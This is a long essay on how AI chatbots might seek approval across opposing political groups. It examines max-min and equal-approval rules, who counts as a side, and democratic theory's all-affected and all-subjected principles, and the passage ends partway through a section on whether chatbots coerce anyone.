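# Who counts as a side when an AI seeks approval across opposing groups

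## How an AI can seek approval across groups, and why it needs a list of sides

Cross-group approval is a design aim for AI systems that answer contested questions. The aim is to give answers that members of each opposing group find acceptable, even though the groups still disagree about the question. Each group whose approval the designers measure separately is a side. Companies and governments both have an interest in this aim because many people now learn about politics from chatbots. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors in July 2025, and that AI companies have since tuned their models using their own neutrality tests.

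The idea is older than chatbots. Wikipedia's editors have long tried to write about disputes so that each main party finds its own view stated accurately. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes a similar pattern in online platforms, called "diverse approval", in which an item earns credit when people who would normally disagree with its author approve of it. Community Notes, the X (formerly Twitter) feature that lets volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts, publishes a note only after raters with differing viewpoints have found it helpful. Polis, an online consultation tool, sorts participants into two to five clusters by their votes and shows how much support each comment has in each cluster.

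### One question and three answers

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, applied this aim to a hard case. He asked a small language model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, and regenerated the reply until he had three different answers. One concluded that the war was not a fundamental example of genocide, and another that the evidence suggested it might be one. The third gave arguments for and against the label and left the question open. Stray expects the third answer to do best, but he treats that as a guess until somebody shows all three to people on both sides and counts who approves.

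Stray would ask raters, "does it fairly represent your view, among others?", and he distinguishes this from asking whether it is the text they want. A committed partisan wants text that argues their own case, but could still agree that an answer full of opposing arguments represents their view fairly. Stray uses "approval" as shorthand for a yes to the question about fair representation.

The wording changed when Stray and others ran a large survey. Participants rated their agreement with several statements, including "This AI response includes my view", but the main results are for "I approve of this AI response". Ratings on all the statements were correlated and produced similar rankings, so the change probably matters little. Still, the main statement is closer than Stray's original question to a measure of whether people like an answer, and someone who dislikes seeing the other side's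 case can more easily give the answer a low rating.

### Two rules for picking the winner

Suppose a survey has now given every candidate answer an approval rate on every side. The designers still need a rule for choosing among the answers. They could average over everyone, but an average can favour an answer that a large group loves and a small group detests. Max-min approval guards against this by scoring each answer by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. If $s_i(x,y)$ stands for the share of side $i$ that approves of answer $y$ to question $x$, the rule selects

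$$\arg\max_{y}\ \min_{i}\ s_i(x,y)$$

In words: find each answer's lowest approval rate, then take the answer whose lowest rate is highest.

The rule comes from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists it beside utilitarian averages as one of several competing ways to combine preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applied it to training language models, citing the economist Amartya Sen for the egalitarian principle that society should maximise the utility of its worst-off individual. The training method instead maximises the satisfaction of the worst-served group, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Someone must therefore define the groups before the method can be used, whereas the principle for individuals needs no list of groups because each person is counted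 separately.

Maximum equal approval is Stray's own standard. It asks for the highest approval that all sides can reach at about the same rate. Stray and colleagues turn this into a formula for two sides, and it works in two steps. The designers first discard any answer that another answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. The answers left over form the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}(x)$. Starting from any answer on the frontier, a designer can win more approval on one side only by giving some up on the other. The designers then take the frontier answer with the least imbalance:

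$$\text{chosen answer} = \underset{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)}{\arg\min}\; f(s_1, s_2)$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the approval rates of answer $y$ on the two sides, and $f$ measures how unequal they are, most simply as the gap $|s_1 - s_2|$. The method must discard the beaten answers first, because otherwise an evasive reply that 5% of each side approved of would count as perfectly balanced and could win.

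Stray and colleagues point out that $f$ could also be a ratio of the two rates, or could reward a high minimum, which is the max-min rule again. In theory, the choice makes no difference when there are two sides, some answers favour each side, and the frontier has no gaps, as it would with an unlimited supply of slightly different answers. Along the frontier, more approval on one side means less on the other, so there is exactly one point where the two rates are equal and the imbalance is zero. Moving away from that point in either direction lowers one side's approval, so the minimum is also highest there. Max-min approval and maximum equal approval are therefore reached at the same point.

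Real tests compare a handful of answers, and the rules can then select different winners. For example, 52% of side 1 and 50% of side 2 might approve of one answer, and 51% and 70% of another. Neither answer has higher approval on both sides. Minimising the gap selects the first, while max-min approval selects the second, because its lower rate is 51% rather than 50%. Minimising the gap would therefore give up twenty points of approval on side 2 to gain one on side 1, which is hard to defend. In the survey data of Stray and colleagues, the choice of $f$ seldom changed the winner. Their proof of a single equal point covers only two sides, although they say the definition extends to more.

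Under either rule, the winning answer may be unpopular. Stray cites the hostile media effect, the well-replicated finding that people with strong views see even careful, balanced coverage as biased against them. He suggests that the highest equal approval rate for an answer on Gaza might be no more than 20% on each side.

### The case for the aim

Stray rejects two simpler ideas of neutrality. An AI trained never to change anyone's political views would have to hide good evidence, because good evidence changes views. An AI told to stick to objective facts could still mislead people by choosing which facts to include and how to frame them. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position*, arguing that true political neutrality is neither feasible nor universally desirable, though they think it is worth approximating.

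Stray's first positive reason is equal respect. He argues that the method is fair because the people who hold opposing views on Gaza have equal dignity, whether or not their views are equally good. He compares this with conflict mediators who call themselves "multi-partial", meaning that they favour every party equally. He also argues that a widely used system needs a default, because it is asked about thousands of disputes that its designers never foresaw, and no designer can work out the right stance on each. His example is the question of which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Research he cites found that language models answered it differently in Armenian and in Azerbaijani.

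The other reason is trust. Drawing on the study of conflict, Stray and colleagues argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep a mediator legitimate in the eyes of both sides. They would rather have one information source that everyone trusts than several rival sources, each trusted by one camp. They don't want every AI to work this way and accept that some people will build AI for advocacy, but they regard a supply of broadly trusted models as a public good. In their survey, participants' approval of an answer correlated with saying that they trusted the AI and would use it again. This is encouraging, but a correlation within one short survey cannot show that people would stay with a shared source if a flattering partisan one were available.

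These reasons don't all support the method equally well. Respect is owed to individual people, whereas maximum equal approval seeks equality between sides. If a hundred people fall into sides of 45, 45 and 10, one person's change of mind moves the small side's approval rate by ten points and a large side's by about two. Stray and colleagues welcome this tilt towards smaller sides because smaller groups often have less power. They also discuss the objection that formal equality between unequal parties merely preserves the existing order. They reply in part that people often dispute which side holds the power, so treating the sides symmetrically is the safest starting point. They leave open whether one side's approval should count for more in some conflicts.

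The argument from trust applies to groups more directly, since whole groups can switch to their own sources. But it seems to support a different list of sides than equal respect does. A designer who wants to keep a common source would worry most about groups whose departure would split the public, and would have less reason to list a small group that has nowhere else to go. Under equal respect, that group's size and lack of alternatives are no reason to leave it out.

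### How a third side changes the result

The list of sides can determine the outcome by itself. In the Gaza question, side 1 might reject the word "genocide", side 2 might accept it, and side 3 might hold that only a court may apply it. Answer X gives the two political cases at length, while answer Y gives them more briefly and also describes the state of the law. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Side 1 | Side 2 | Side 3 | Lowest rate, sides 1 and 2 | Lowest rate, all three sides |
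|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 55% |

With two sides on the list, X wins by 70 to 60. With three, Y wins by 55 to 20, even though both answers and everyone's opinions of them are the same as before.

Maximum equal approval also switches from X to Y when side 3 is counted. With only sides 1 and 2, X beats Y on both, so Y drops out before imbalances are compared. Adding side 3 returns Y to the frontier, because Y does better than X with that side. Y then wins because its best and worst approval rates are five points apart, compared with fifty for X.

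The table does not show how many people are on side 3. Y would win under either rule whether side 3 were a third of the public or one person in a thousand.

### Whom to poll, how to divide them, how to weigh them

"Who are the sides?" sounds like one question, but a designer who answers it makes three separate choices.

One choice is whose approval to poll. Stray and colleagues recruited raters only in the United States, which suits their questions about American policy. If a designer reused the same panel for the Gaza question, it would include no Israelis or Palestinians living in the region, and no later calculation could supply their missing ratings.

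Another is how to divide the people polled. Suppose the survey does reach the members of side 3, but the designers count them as part of side 2, where they make up a tenth of the enlarged group. That group now approves of X at 65% and of Y at 59.5%. Side 1's approval is still 70% for X and 60% for Y, so X wins again. Everyone has taken part and every rating has counted, but averaging has hidden the legalists' objection. In this example, their objection changes the result only when they make up more than two-ninths of the merged side.

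Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example from a related task, in which a model should reproduce how often people choose each option. Two groups of equal size favour option A at rates of 80% and 20%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right but is wrong by 60 percentage points on each group. They conclude that anyone who claims to represent people's differing preferences must state whose preferences define success, and that agreement with a whole population is not evidence of agreement with the groups within it. They also caution that finer groups leave fewer respondents for each estimate.

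The designers also have to choose how much weight each side gets. With weights of 45%, 45% and 10% for the three sides, a weighted average gives X 65% and Y 59.5%, so X wins. A harmonic mean with the same weights, which low rates pull down more, gives X 56% and Y 59%, so Y wins. Under max-min approval, the extreme case, the weights have no effect, and Y wins by 55% to 20%. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves a similar result for deciding which feedback to collect on a fixed budget. A parameter shifts its scoring rule towards max-min, and past a certain value the weighted and unweighted versions select the same allocation.

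Max-min approval gives every listed side the same power to lower an answer's score, so a designer who adopts it has already settled how to weight the sides. A place on the list gives a small group much more influence than a 10% weight would, so disputes shift from how much weight a group should get to whether it should be listed. Designers can reduce this effect by letting the target rate vary with a side's size, an option Stray and colleagues mention but don't pursue.

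Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, lists similar decisions for any AI that is supposed to follow the combined ethical views of society. Its designers must decide on standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum argues that they must decide at the outset and cannot "let the AI figure it out", because any procedure the AI used to do so would already assume some answer. Standing corresponds to the choice of whom to poll, and weighing is part of aggregation. Baum's scheme combines the views of individuals and has no separate step for dividing people into sides. Cross-group approval needs that step because it compares approval rates, which have to be calculated for particular groups.

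Stray gives only partial guidance on which groups count as sides. He writes that the sides depend on the issue, and that there are roughly as many as there are groups with major positions in the debate. He also thinks that testers can handle only a few groups at a time, perhaps three to five. In a later survey, he and others assumed two sides for every question, and they concede in their report that people may dispute who should be included.

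### The boundary problem

Democratic theorists were asking whom to count long before anyone polled people about chatbots. They call the people entitled to take part in a democratic decision the demos. The question of who should belong to the demos, and on what grounds, is known as the boundary problem, a name the political theorist Frederick Whelan gave it in 1983. Arrhenius explains in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that a fair voting method doesn't make a decision democratic unless the right group uses it.

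Arrhenius illustrates this with Northern Ireland. Voters there and in the Republic of Ireland both held referendums on the Good Friday Agreement, while the people of Great Britain were represented only by their government. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have seen those boundaries as arbitrary and the result as a kind of gerrymander. Both could be sincere democrats who fully accepted majority rule, because they disagreed about which population's majority should decide. On a smaller scale, only city residents could vote in Stockholm's referendum on congestion charges, and many people thought that suburban commuters should have had a say as well. A vote cannot simply settle who belongs, because somebody must first decide who may vote on that question.

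David Miller, in a chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), argues that theorists tend to conflate several parts of the boundary problem. Constituency concerns who takes part in the decision, domain concerns where and to whom the decision applies, and scope concerns which matters the body may decide. For a chatbot, the constituency is the people whose approval the designers poll, the domain is the users who will receive the answer, and the scope is the questions the designers treat as contested. Miller holds that these parts should fit together. They fit poorly when a chatbot's designers survey one country but its answers reach users worldwide.

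The parallel is limited because the boundary problem mainly concerns whom to poll. Officials can count the votes in an ordinary referendum without sorting voters into camps. An AI that balances approval must also sort people into sides, and even a perfect theory of who should have a vote would not determine those sides. Two designers could agree on everyone who deserves a say about the Gaza question and still disagree over whether the legalists are a side.

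People disagree about how to decide who belongs on the list. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects would get a say. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone whom the decision-maker's power binds or coerces would get one. Some designers use stipulated sides, meaning they name the sides in advance from groups that a political community already recognises, such as its parties or national groups. Others prefer inferred sides, which an algorithm finds in people's votes, ratings or survey answers.

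## Counting everyone the AI's answers affect

Defenders of the all-affected principle trace it to Roman law. Under a law of 531, guardians who shared the care of one ward all had to consent before anyone could end the arrangement. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, translate the law's maxim as "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Medieval lawyers extended the maxim to many other matters. The political scientist Robert Dahl brought the idea into modern democratic theory. He held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government, and thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find.

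The Roman guardians were few and known, and each had a veto. Modern defenders want everyone a decision affects to have influence, but not a veto. Max-min approval is closer to the Roman rule in one respect, because any listed side can block an answer by withholding its approval.

### Why being affected might earn a say

Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, gives two reasons for the principle. Decision-makers may disregard the interests of people who have no influence over them, and having some influence over what happens to you is part of being autonomous. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), specifies two interests that count, self-development (the chance to develop one's abilities) and self-determination (the chance to govern one's own life, alone and together with others). Everyone has an equal moral claim to both. Warren infers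 that a fair vote inside one country cannot excuse what the decision does to people outside it, who may experience the result as tyranny.

Neither argument depends on the decision-maker being a government. Many theories of democracy start with the state because it can coerce people, but Fung points out that an employer can restrict a worker's freedom just as much without passing a law, so he applies the principle to companies, charities and public agencies too. Fung and Gray illustrate this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some regions get milder weather and others get worse storms. The people facing the storms have no vote in Texas, and the billionaire is not a government.

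This reach makes the all-affected principle attractive for AI, because a company that tunes a chatbot affects many people without giving orders to any of them. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) propose treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected one. The narrower principle seems at first to fit such a company less well.

Organisations can accept the principle and still fail to follow it. Fung cites a study in which researchers asked leaders of international development charities whom they ought to answer to. The leaders named the people their programmes serve, host governments, staff, donors and board members, but said that in practice they answered mainly to donors and boards. A chatbot company that polled only its paying customers would have a similar gap between whom it should answer to and whom it does.

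### A decision settles whom it affects

Suppose a town must build a power plant on either its eastern or its western border, and the smoke will reach the neighbours on whichever side it picks. Before the town chooses, nobody can say which neighbours the choice will affect, and so which of them should vote. The choice also depends on who votes, since the eastern neighbours would vote for the western site. In a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, the political theorist Robert Goodin used this argument to conclude that the principle is incoherent if it covers only the people a decision actually affects, because nobody can identify those people until the vote is over.

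Chatbot designers face the same circularity. One answer about immigration might discuss crime among a particular national group, while another might discuss only wages. The first affects members of that group in a way the second does not, but the designers have to recruit raters before they know which answer will be chosen.

Fung thinks Goodin's verdict is too quick. He imagines two neighbouring towns, A and B, whose decisions don't affect each other, so each town's voters are exactly the people its decisions affect. If the border moved by a few blocks, the towns would make slightly different decisions, and the new arrangement could satisfy the principle just as well. Goodin has shown that the principle doesn't pick out a single correct set of voters, but Fung sees no reason why it should. If A later builds plants that send toxins into B, B's residents gain a claim to influence A's decisions,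 and the boundary should change. Fung treats the principle as a continuing reason to revise who gets a vote, and doesn't expect it to settle the question permanently.

His reply suits AI developers better than states. Companies replace their models several times a year and could recruit different raters each time, whereas a country rarely changes who is in its electorate. But the residents of B gain their claim only after A has begun to pollute. Fung accepts that such delays will occur and hopes they will be brief. If a chatbot's answers demeaned a group, the group would have to put up with them until somebody noticed the harm and changed the panel.

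### From the possibly affected to the whole world

Goodin's own solution was to include everyone a decision could possibly affect, so both the eastern and the western neighbours would vote on the power plant. But somebody chose to put those two sites on the agenda. The town could have considered a dam instead, which would have affected villages downstream. If the villagers have no say over the agenda, they are left out before the vote. Goodin therefore had to include everyone who might be affected by any decision on any possible agenda. Almost any government could do something that harmed almost anyone, so he ended up "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

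Fung and Gray recount that a friend in Latin America told Dahl, half seriously, that people there should be allowed to vote in American elections. Dahl found some wisdom in the remark, since those elections have profound consequences for Latin America.

Critics treat the world demos as a reason to reject the principle, partly because of scale. Larger political units can deal with more of the problems that matter to people, but each member has less influence over what the unit does. Fung objects that under a world government, people would give up nearly all meaningful influence in exchange for a tiny share in decisions that hardly concern them.

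A world poll is easier to run than a world election because it needs only a sample, but that sample can include very few of the people with most at stake. One of Stray's examples is the question of which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Armenia and Azerbaijan together have about 13 million of the world's eight billion people, so a random world sample of 1,000 would include one or two of them. The winning answer would be the one that appealed to people who may never have heard of the place.

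Goodin has since described a more modest arrangement in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, a chapter in Fung and Gray (2024), *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*. He argues that living near one another was only ever a rough sign that people's dealings were frequent, deep, wide-ranging and certain. People now have such dealings with others far away, so voting rights should extend to those others too. Local voters would still control local matters. A higher tier of government, in which everyone affected across borders had a vote, would handle only what lower tiers could not or would not handle well. Designers could copy this structure by polling residents and commuters about Stockholm's congestion charges and a much wider panel about climate change.

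### Consideration without a vote

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Four men propose to a woman, and her choice will deeply affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries.

Fung replies by restricting the principle to organisations whose decisions regularly or deeply affect a person's important interests. Warren replies that a vote by the suitors would override the woman's self-determination, which is one of the interests the principle exists to protect. Both replies deal with the marriage case, but in making them Fung and Warren concede that a large stake isn't enough to earn a vote. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes the broader criticism that arguments for global democracy leave it unclear what is wrong with being affected. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop has suffered a real loss,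 but few people would say he was wronged or should have had a vote on whether the shop could open.

Perry, in *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks that many objections to the principle rely on the assumption that people who are affected in any way, however slightly, must get a full vote. Perry would instead match different kinds of effect with different kinds of influence. People with an ongoing relationship to a particular community would get voting rights, while other affected people could use channels such as public hearings, protest and public discussion.

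Fung takes an even broader view of influence, which he illustrates with wages. Workers can bargain with their employer or vote for politicians who will raise the minimum wage. They can also have influence without doing anything. Generous welfare benefits make them less dependent on the job, so the employer has to treat them better, and strong local norms about fair pay may have a similar effect. Counting this passive influence makes the principle much easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. Workers whose employer respects a custom have some protection, but they don't control whether it lasts. Fung says that any institutions built on the principle must leave substantial room for active influence.

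Valentini, in *Who Should Decide* (2024), goes further and rejects the search for a general principle of inclusion. She holds that facts such as whether someone is affected often matter to how a decision should be made but don't settle who should make it. On this view, legislators might owe foreigners a careful assessment of the harm a law would do them without owing them a vote.

A chatbot's designers could give migrants consideration of this kind by checking that answers describe them accurately and by studying what harm the answers might do. Giving migrants a say would mean letting their ratings help select the answer. Arrhenius distinguishes democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power, from democracy as a practical method of making decisions, and a method may serve the ideal without copying it directly. Designers could therefore accept that everyone affected should ideally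 have a say without polling all of them about every answer. But they would need evidence that their substitute led to similar results. If they never asked migrants to rate anything, they would have to guess what migrants would accept, which polling was supposed to avoid.

### A say in proportion to the stake

Another reply to the world demos is to weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. Everyone on Earth could then vote on Nagorno-Karabakh, but most of those votes would count for almost nothing. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed weighting votes in proportion to stakes, arguing that equal moral worth requires it. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, defend a strict version, in which the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision at hand affects their interests, whatever weight they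 have in other decisions.

Warren finds the reasoning compelling but doubts the public would ever accept it. People see an equal vote as public recognition that they are worth as much as anyone else, and unequal votes would look like different classes of citizenship. He also expects people who pay for public services to become less willing to support those services if their votes count for less. He would keep votes equal and let other kinds of influence vary. Parents, for example, already have extra influence over schools through parent-teacher associations.

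Measuring stakes is also difficult. Perry argues that power has different kinds of effects, such as pressure to conform, punishment, and demeaning stereotypes that people come to believe about themselves, which are hard to compare on one scale. In his later chapter, Goodin adds that if people could gain votes by reporting a high stake, many would exaggerate. He prefers giving each person one vote when a body decides many different matters, because someone with little at stake in one decision will probably have more at stake in another, so the differences roughly cancel out. He admits that this may fail for a body with a single purpose, such as a school or water board.

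Warren's objection is weaker when the votes are survey ratings, because pollsters routinely give some respondents more weight than others without anyone losing standing as a citizen. Goodin's points still apply fully. If designers list the sides separately for each question, each list is like a water board, with no other questions to balance the stakes. Designers could use his argument for equal votes if a single panel judged the model's answers to thousands of questions together. They would also have to guard against people exaggerating their stakes, since a heavier weight could change what a chatbot tells millions of people.

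### Whom an answer on immigration affects

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their country should admit fewer immigrants. The user has an interest in an answer that doesn't mislead them. Other voters have an interest too, because the chatbot may give many people similar answers and so influence an election whose result they must all live with. Immigrants already in the country could be affected by new laws and by how their neighbours treat them. People abroad who hope to immigrate may have the most at stake, because the policy could decide where they spend their lives. They can't vote on it, and Perry notes that states normally ignore non-residents' voices completely.

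Someone abroad can have a large stake in a policy without having a large stake in an AI's answer about it. The answer affects them only if it changes what users believe, those beliefs change how users vote, and the votes change the law. One reply to one user will almost never do that. But designers decide how the model will respond to everyone who asks, so the pattern of replies matters more than any single one. Fung's test fits this decision well because it looks at what an organisation does regularly.

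The strength of would-be immigrants' claim therefore depends partly on how much the chatbot influences policy. If it has little influence, their complaint about having no say is mainly against the government, and the chatbot's designers may owe them only accuracy and fair treatment. If it has a lot of influence, it is hard to see why a user who asked out of curiosity should count for more than someone whose future home depends on the policy.

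Weighting the ratings by people's stakes in the policy could undermine the poll's purpose. If would-be immigrants received most of the weight, the winning answer might be unacceptable to both political camps in the country, and the chatbot would lose both camps' trust. Making would-be immigrants one of three sides would avoid this under max-min approval, because no side could outvote the other two. But grouping them together would hide their disagreements about immigration. An engineer might favour a points system that admits engineers and keeps most other applicants out, while a farm labourer would reject it.

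### When both sides share a prejudice

The argument for counting everyone an AI's answers affect is most persuasive when two opposed groups agree on something that harms a third. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that some people on the political left and right probably share a prejudice against a particular disadvantaged minority. A system that rewards agreement between left and right could then reward that prejudice.

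In this invented example, a disparaged minority makes up 3% of the public, and the rest divides equally into left and right. A prejudiced answer has 75% approval on both the left and the right but only 5% in the minority. A fairer answer has 65% approval in the majority and 60% in the minority.

| Whose approval counts, and how | Prejudiced answer | Fairer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 75% | 65% |
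| Everyone, as individuals with equal weight | 72.9% | 64.9% |
| Everyone, with each minority member counting six times | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Lowest rate, with the minority as a side | 5% | 60% |

If the designers poll only the majority, the prejudiced answer looks neutral because left and right approve of it equally and at a high rate. Polling the minority as individuals lowers total approval by only 2.1 points, less than the usual margin of error of about 2.7 points in a poll of 1,000 people. If the minority's members are spread evenly across left and right, both sides still approve equally, at 72.9%. The designers could count every affected person's rating equally, as a simple version of the principle requires, and still not notice the problem.

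If the minority counted as a side, the prejudiced answer's lowest approval rate would be 5%, and the fairer answer would easily win under max-min approval.

Weighting people by their stakes gives a less decisive result. The fairer answer wins only if each member of the minority counts for at least about 5.9 times as much as anyone else. That may be easy to justify if the answer affects whether they can rent a home or walk the streets safely, while most other people have a passing interest. But nobody can measure stakes precisely enough to distinguish a factor of five from a factor of seven, and that difference changes the winner in this example.

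Designers also can't tell from the ratings alone that prejudice is the problem. Owners of private jets might give an accurate answer about aviation emissions the same 5% approval. To treat the two groups differently, designers have to judge what kind of interest led each group to give low ratings. Fung makes a similar judgment about same-sex marriage, suggesting that a couple's interest in a lasting partnership is more fundamental than a bystander's interest in not being offended. He leaves the general principles for ranking interests to later work, so designers would have to supply their own.

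Ovadya and Thorburn suggest that such systems may need extra constraints on the kinds of agreement they encourage. Designers could, for instance, discard any answer that demeans a group before they count approval. This would protect a minority that has no vote, even if nobody had thought to list it as a side. But it would work only if the designers recognised the prejudice, and they might share it. If the minority were included as a side, its ratings would reveal the problem even when the designers had missed it.

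Warren's account of constituencies comes closest to a method for turning affected individuals into sides. He describes each person as having several essential interests, each shared with a different set of people. Any of those sets can count as a constituency, even if it has no organisation or representatives. The people the prejudiced answer disparages would qualify. But they are also tenants, patients and parents, and Warren gives no rule for choosing among constituencies when a survey has room for only three to five sides. If the question were about housing and the designers listed tenants and landlords as the sides, they would poll every member of the minority, but averaging the responses would still hide the minority's objection.

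## Counting everyone subject to the AI's power

Defenders of the all-subjected principle think people should get a say in a decision if the decision-maker has the power to give them orders, and that a large stake alone isn't enough. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop has a large stake in his rival's decisions, but the rival can't order him to do anything, as a tax office can.

Theorists disagree about what kind of power matters. *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* (Andrić 2020) distinguishes two versions of the principle. Under one, people should have a vote on a decision if and only if it legally binds them; under the other, if and only if the state carrying it out exposes them to coercion. The two versions usually cover the same people, because states punish those who break the law. But a law that carries no penalty binds people without coercing them,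 and a border guard may use force on someone who has never lived under that state's laws.

### Living under someone's rules

Beckman (2023), in *The Boundaries of Democracy*, defends a version based on binding rules and extends it well beyond the law. On his account, people are subject to a decision when it belongs to a working system of rules whose makers claim the right to regulate their conduct. Examples include a state, a company, the International Chess Federation and a local scout club. For Beckman, democracy means that the people whose conduct the rules regulate are the ones who make them.

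A claim to authority counts only if people generally recognise it. If one of Nozick's four suitors announced that the woman had to marry him, his announcement would have no authority. She doesn't tell anyone else what to do by making her own choice, so the suitors have no claim to take part in it, however much it hurts them. Beckman thinks defenders of the all-affected principle explain the case less well, because they have to set some interests aside as private, and deciding which interests are private itself affects everybody.

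Social norms fall outside Beckman's principle. They bind people, but nobody decided that burping at the table is rude, so there is no decision to take part in. But if dinner guests vote on table manners while their host is out of the room and then expect her to comply, she can fairly complain that they left her out.

The other kind is epistemic authority, or authority about what is true. A physics department can give everyone good reason to believe something about quantum mechanics, but it doesn't tell anyone how to behave, so outsiders have no claim to vote on its findings. When a public health department can also impose rules during a pandemic, the people under those rules do have such a claim. Most of what a chatbot does looks more like the physics department's work.

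### Why coercion might earn a say

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, starts from personal autonomy. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he holds that an autonomous person needs the mental capacity to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from other people's wills. Coercion always damages a person's independence, and sometimes also damages their capacities or leaves them with too few options. A landslide and a police roadblock can close the same road, but only the roadblock subjects drivers to someone else's will. The slaves of a generous master may have plenty of good options and still lack autonomy because they are subject to the master's will.

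Abizadeh also understands democratic theory to require that people actually take part in making the laws they live under, on terms that respect their freedom and equality. An enlightened autocrat's laws would not meet this requirement, even if they took everyone's interests into account and everyone had good reason to accept them. A liberal might still find nothing unjust in the laws themselves.

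He applies this to a state's control of its borders. The argument has three steps:

1. Those who exercise coercive political power must justify it democratically to everyone over whom they exercise it.
2. A state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens.
3. The state therefore owes a democratic justification of its border controls to foreigners as well as citizens.

The most important word in this standard is "everyone." Abizadeh argues that the demos has no built-in limit. Many democrats would object that a people must exist before it can govern itself, and that any people has members and non-members. Abizadeh replies that, because of the boundary problem, no democratic vote could have settled who the members were. He also argues that drawing a border exercises power over the people it shuts out, so a state that answers only to its members can never justify the border to everyone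 it coerces.

Abizadeh's conclusion is about who controls borders, and it doesn't require open ones. Citizens and foreigners could set entry rules together, or could agree through shared institutions to let each state set its own. Such institutions hardly exist outside the European Union, so he thinks present border controls lack democratic legitimacy. Defenders of closed borders often appeal to a people's right to determine its own affairs, but he thinks this assumes an answer to the disputed question of which people has that right.

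Abizadeh argues from a narrower principle than the all-affected principle because that makes his argument harder to resist. He doesn't reject the all-affected principle, which would lead to the same result more easily. On his argument, would-be immigrants get a say because guards, fences and deportation orders stand in their way, regardless of how much they have at stake.

Critics have attacked both premises. The political theorist David Miller replied that border controls prevent people from entering but don't coerce them. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that a state owes democratic justification only to people who are subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. A tourist who chooses to spend a week in a country would then have no claim to vote there, which most people would accept. But someone whom border guards turn back once might have no claim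 either.

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide*, doubts that coercion creates a claim to participate. If you tried to force your way into her flat, she or the police could use force to keep you out, and you would have no right to vote on it. A defender might answer that her right to the flat is clear, whereas people who disagree about what rights they have should settle the question together. Valentini also asks why only coercion should create a claim to participate. Coercion can damage autonomy by bending people's wills, but other decisions can damage it too, by drastically reducing people's options. She also doubts that voting restores autonomy, since the outvoted minority must still obey rules it considers wrong.

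Valentini is right that a vote leaves the losers subject to the majority's will. But she accepts that participation can express people's equal status, and this gives the all-subjected principle a better foundation. Rulers treat people as inferiors when they give them orders but no vote. A shopkeeper who attracts a rival's customers doesn't treat the rival as an inferior, even if the rival loses everything.

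### The principle needs a ruler, and may include the world

On Beckman's account, nobody has a claim to participate until a system of rules is in force. Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch an AI assistant in a new country. Its rules don't yet bind anyone there, so the residents have no claim to take part in the decision. They gain a claim to help make the rules on the day of the launch, after the company has already settled the larger question of whether to launch.

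State borders raise the same difficulty, since wars and conquests produced many of them. Beckman replies that his principle doesn't prevent anyone from correcting an unjust border. If a region ought to pass from one state to another, its residents should vote in the old state until the transfer and in the new one afterwards. His reply is consistent, but it leaves open who should decide on the transfer.

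The principle may also include far more people than its defenders intend. They often recommend it as a way to avoid a worldwide electorate, which Goodin derived from the all-affected principle. Andrić reports that Goodin replied in 2016 that many states claim authority to make laws for everyone, including foreigners living abroad. If being bound by a law entitles someone to vote on it, everyone in the world should vote on those laws. Valentini observes that even an ordinary criminal law against stealing on American territory threatens a person in London with punishment if she ever steals in the United States.

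Andrić accepts that people everywhere should have a say in laws that claim to bind people everywhere. He points out that a state can avoid having to give everyone a say by not making such laws. It couldn't avoid this under Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, because even the laws it never passed would count. Andrić's reply works better against Goodin's examples than against Abizadeh, because a state can do without worldwide criminal laws but can hardly do without a rule about who may enter. Goodin and Arrhenius conclude that the all-subjected principle has serious difficulties even in its best form, and that the all-affected principle must supplement it in any case.

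### Whether a chatbot coerces anyone

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine whether coercion gives the public, rather than experts in ethics, a claim to choose the values that developers build into AI. Reasonable people disagree about which values are right, whether there are right answers, and how anyone could find them. Developers therefore can't justify a model's constraints simply by showing that the constraints are correct. A democratic procedure might justify them instead.

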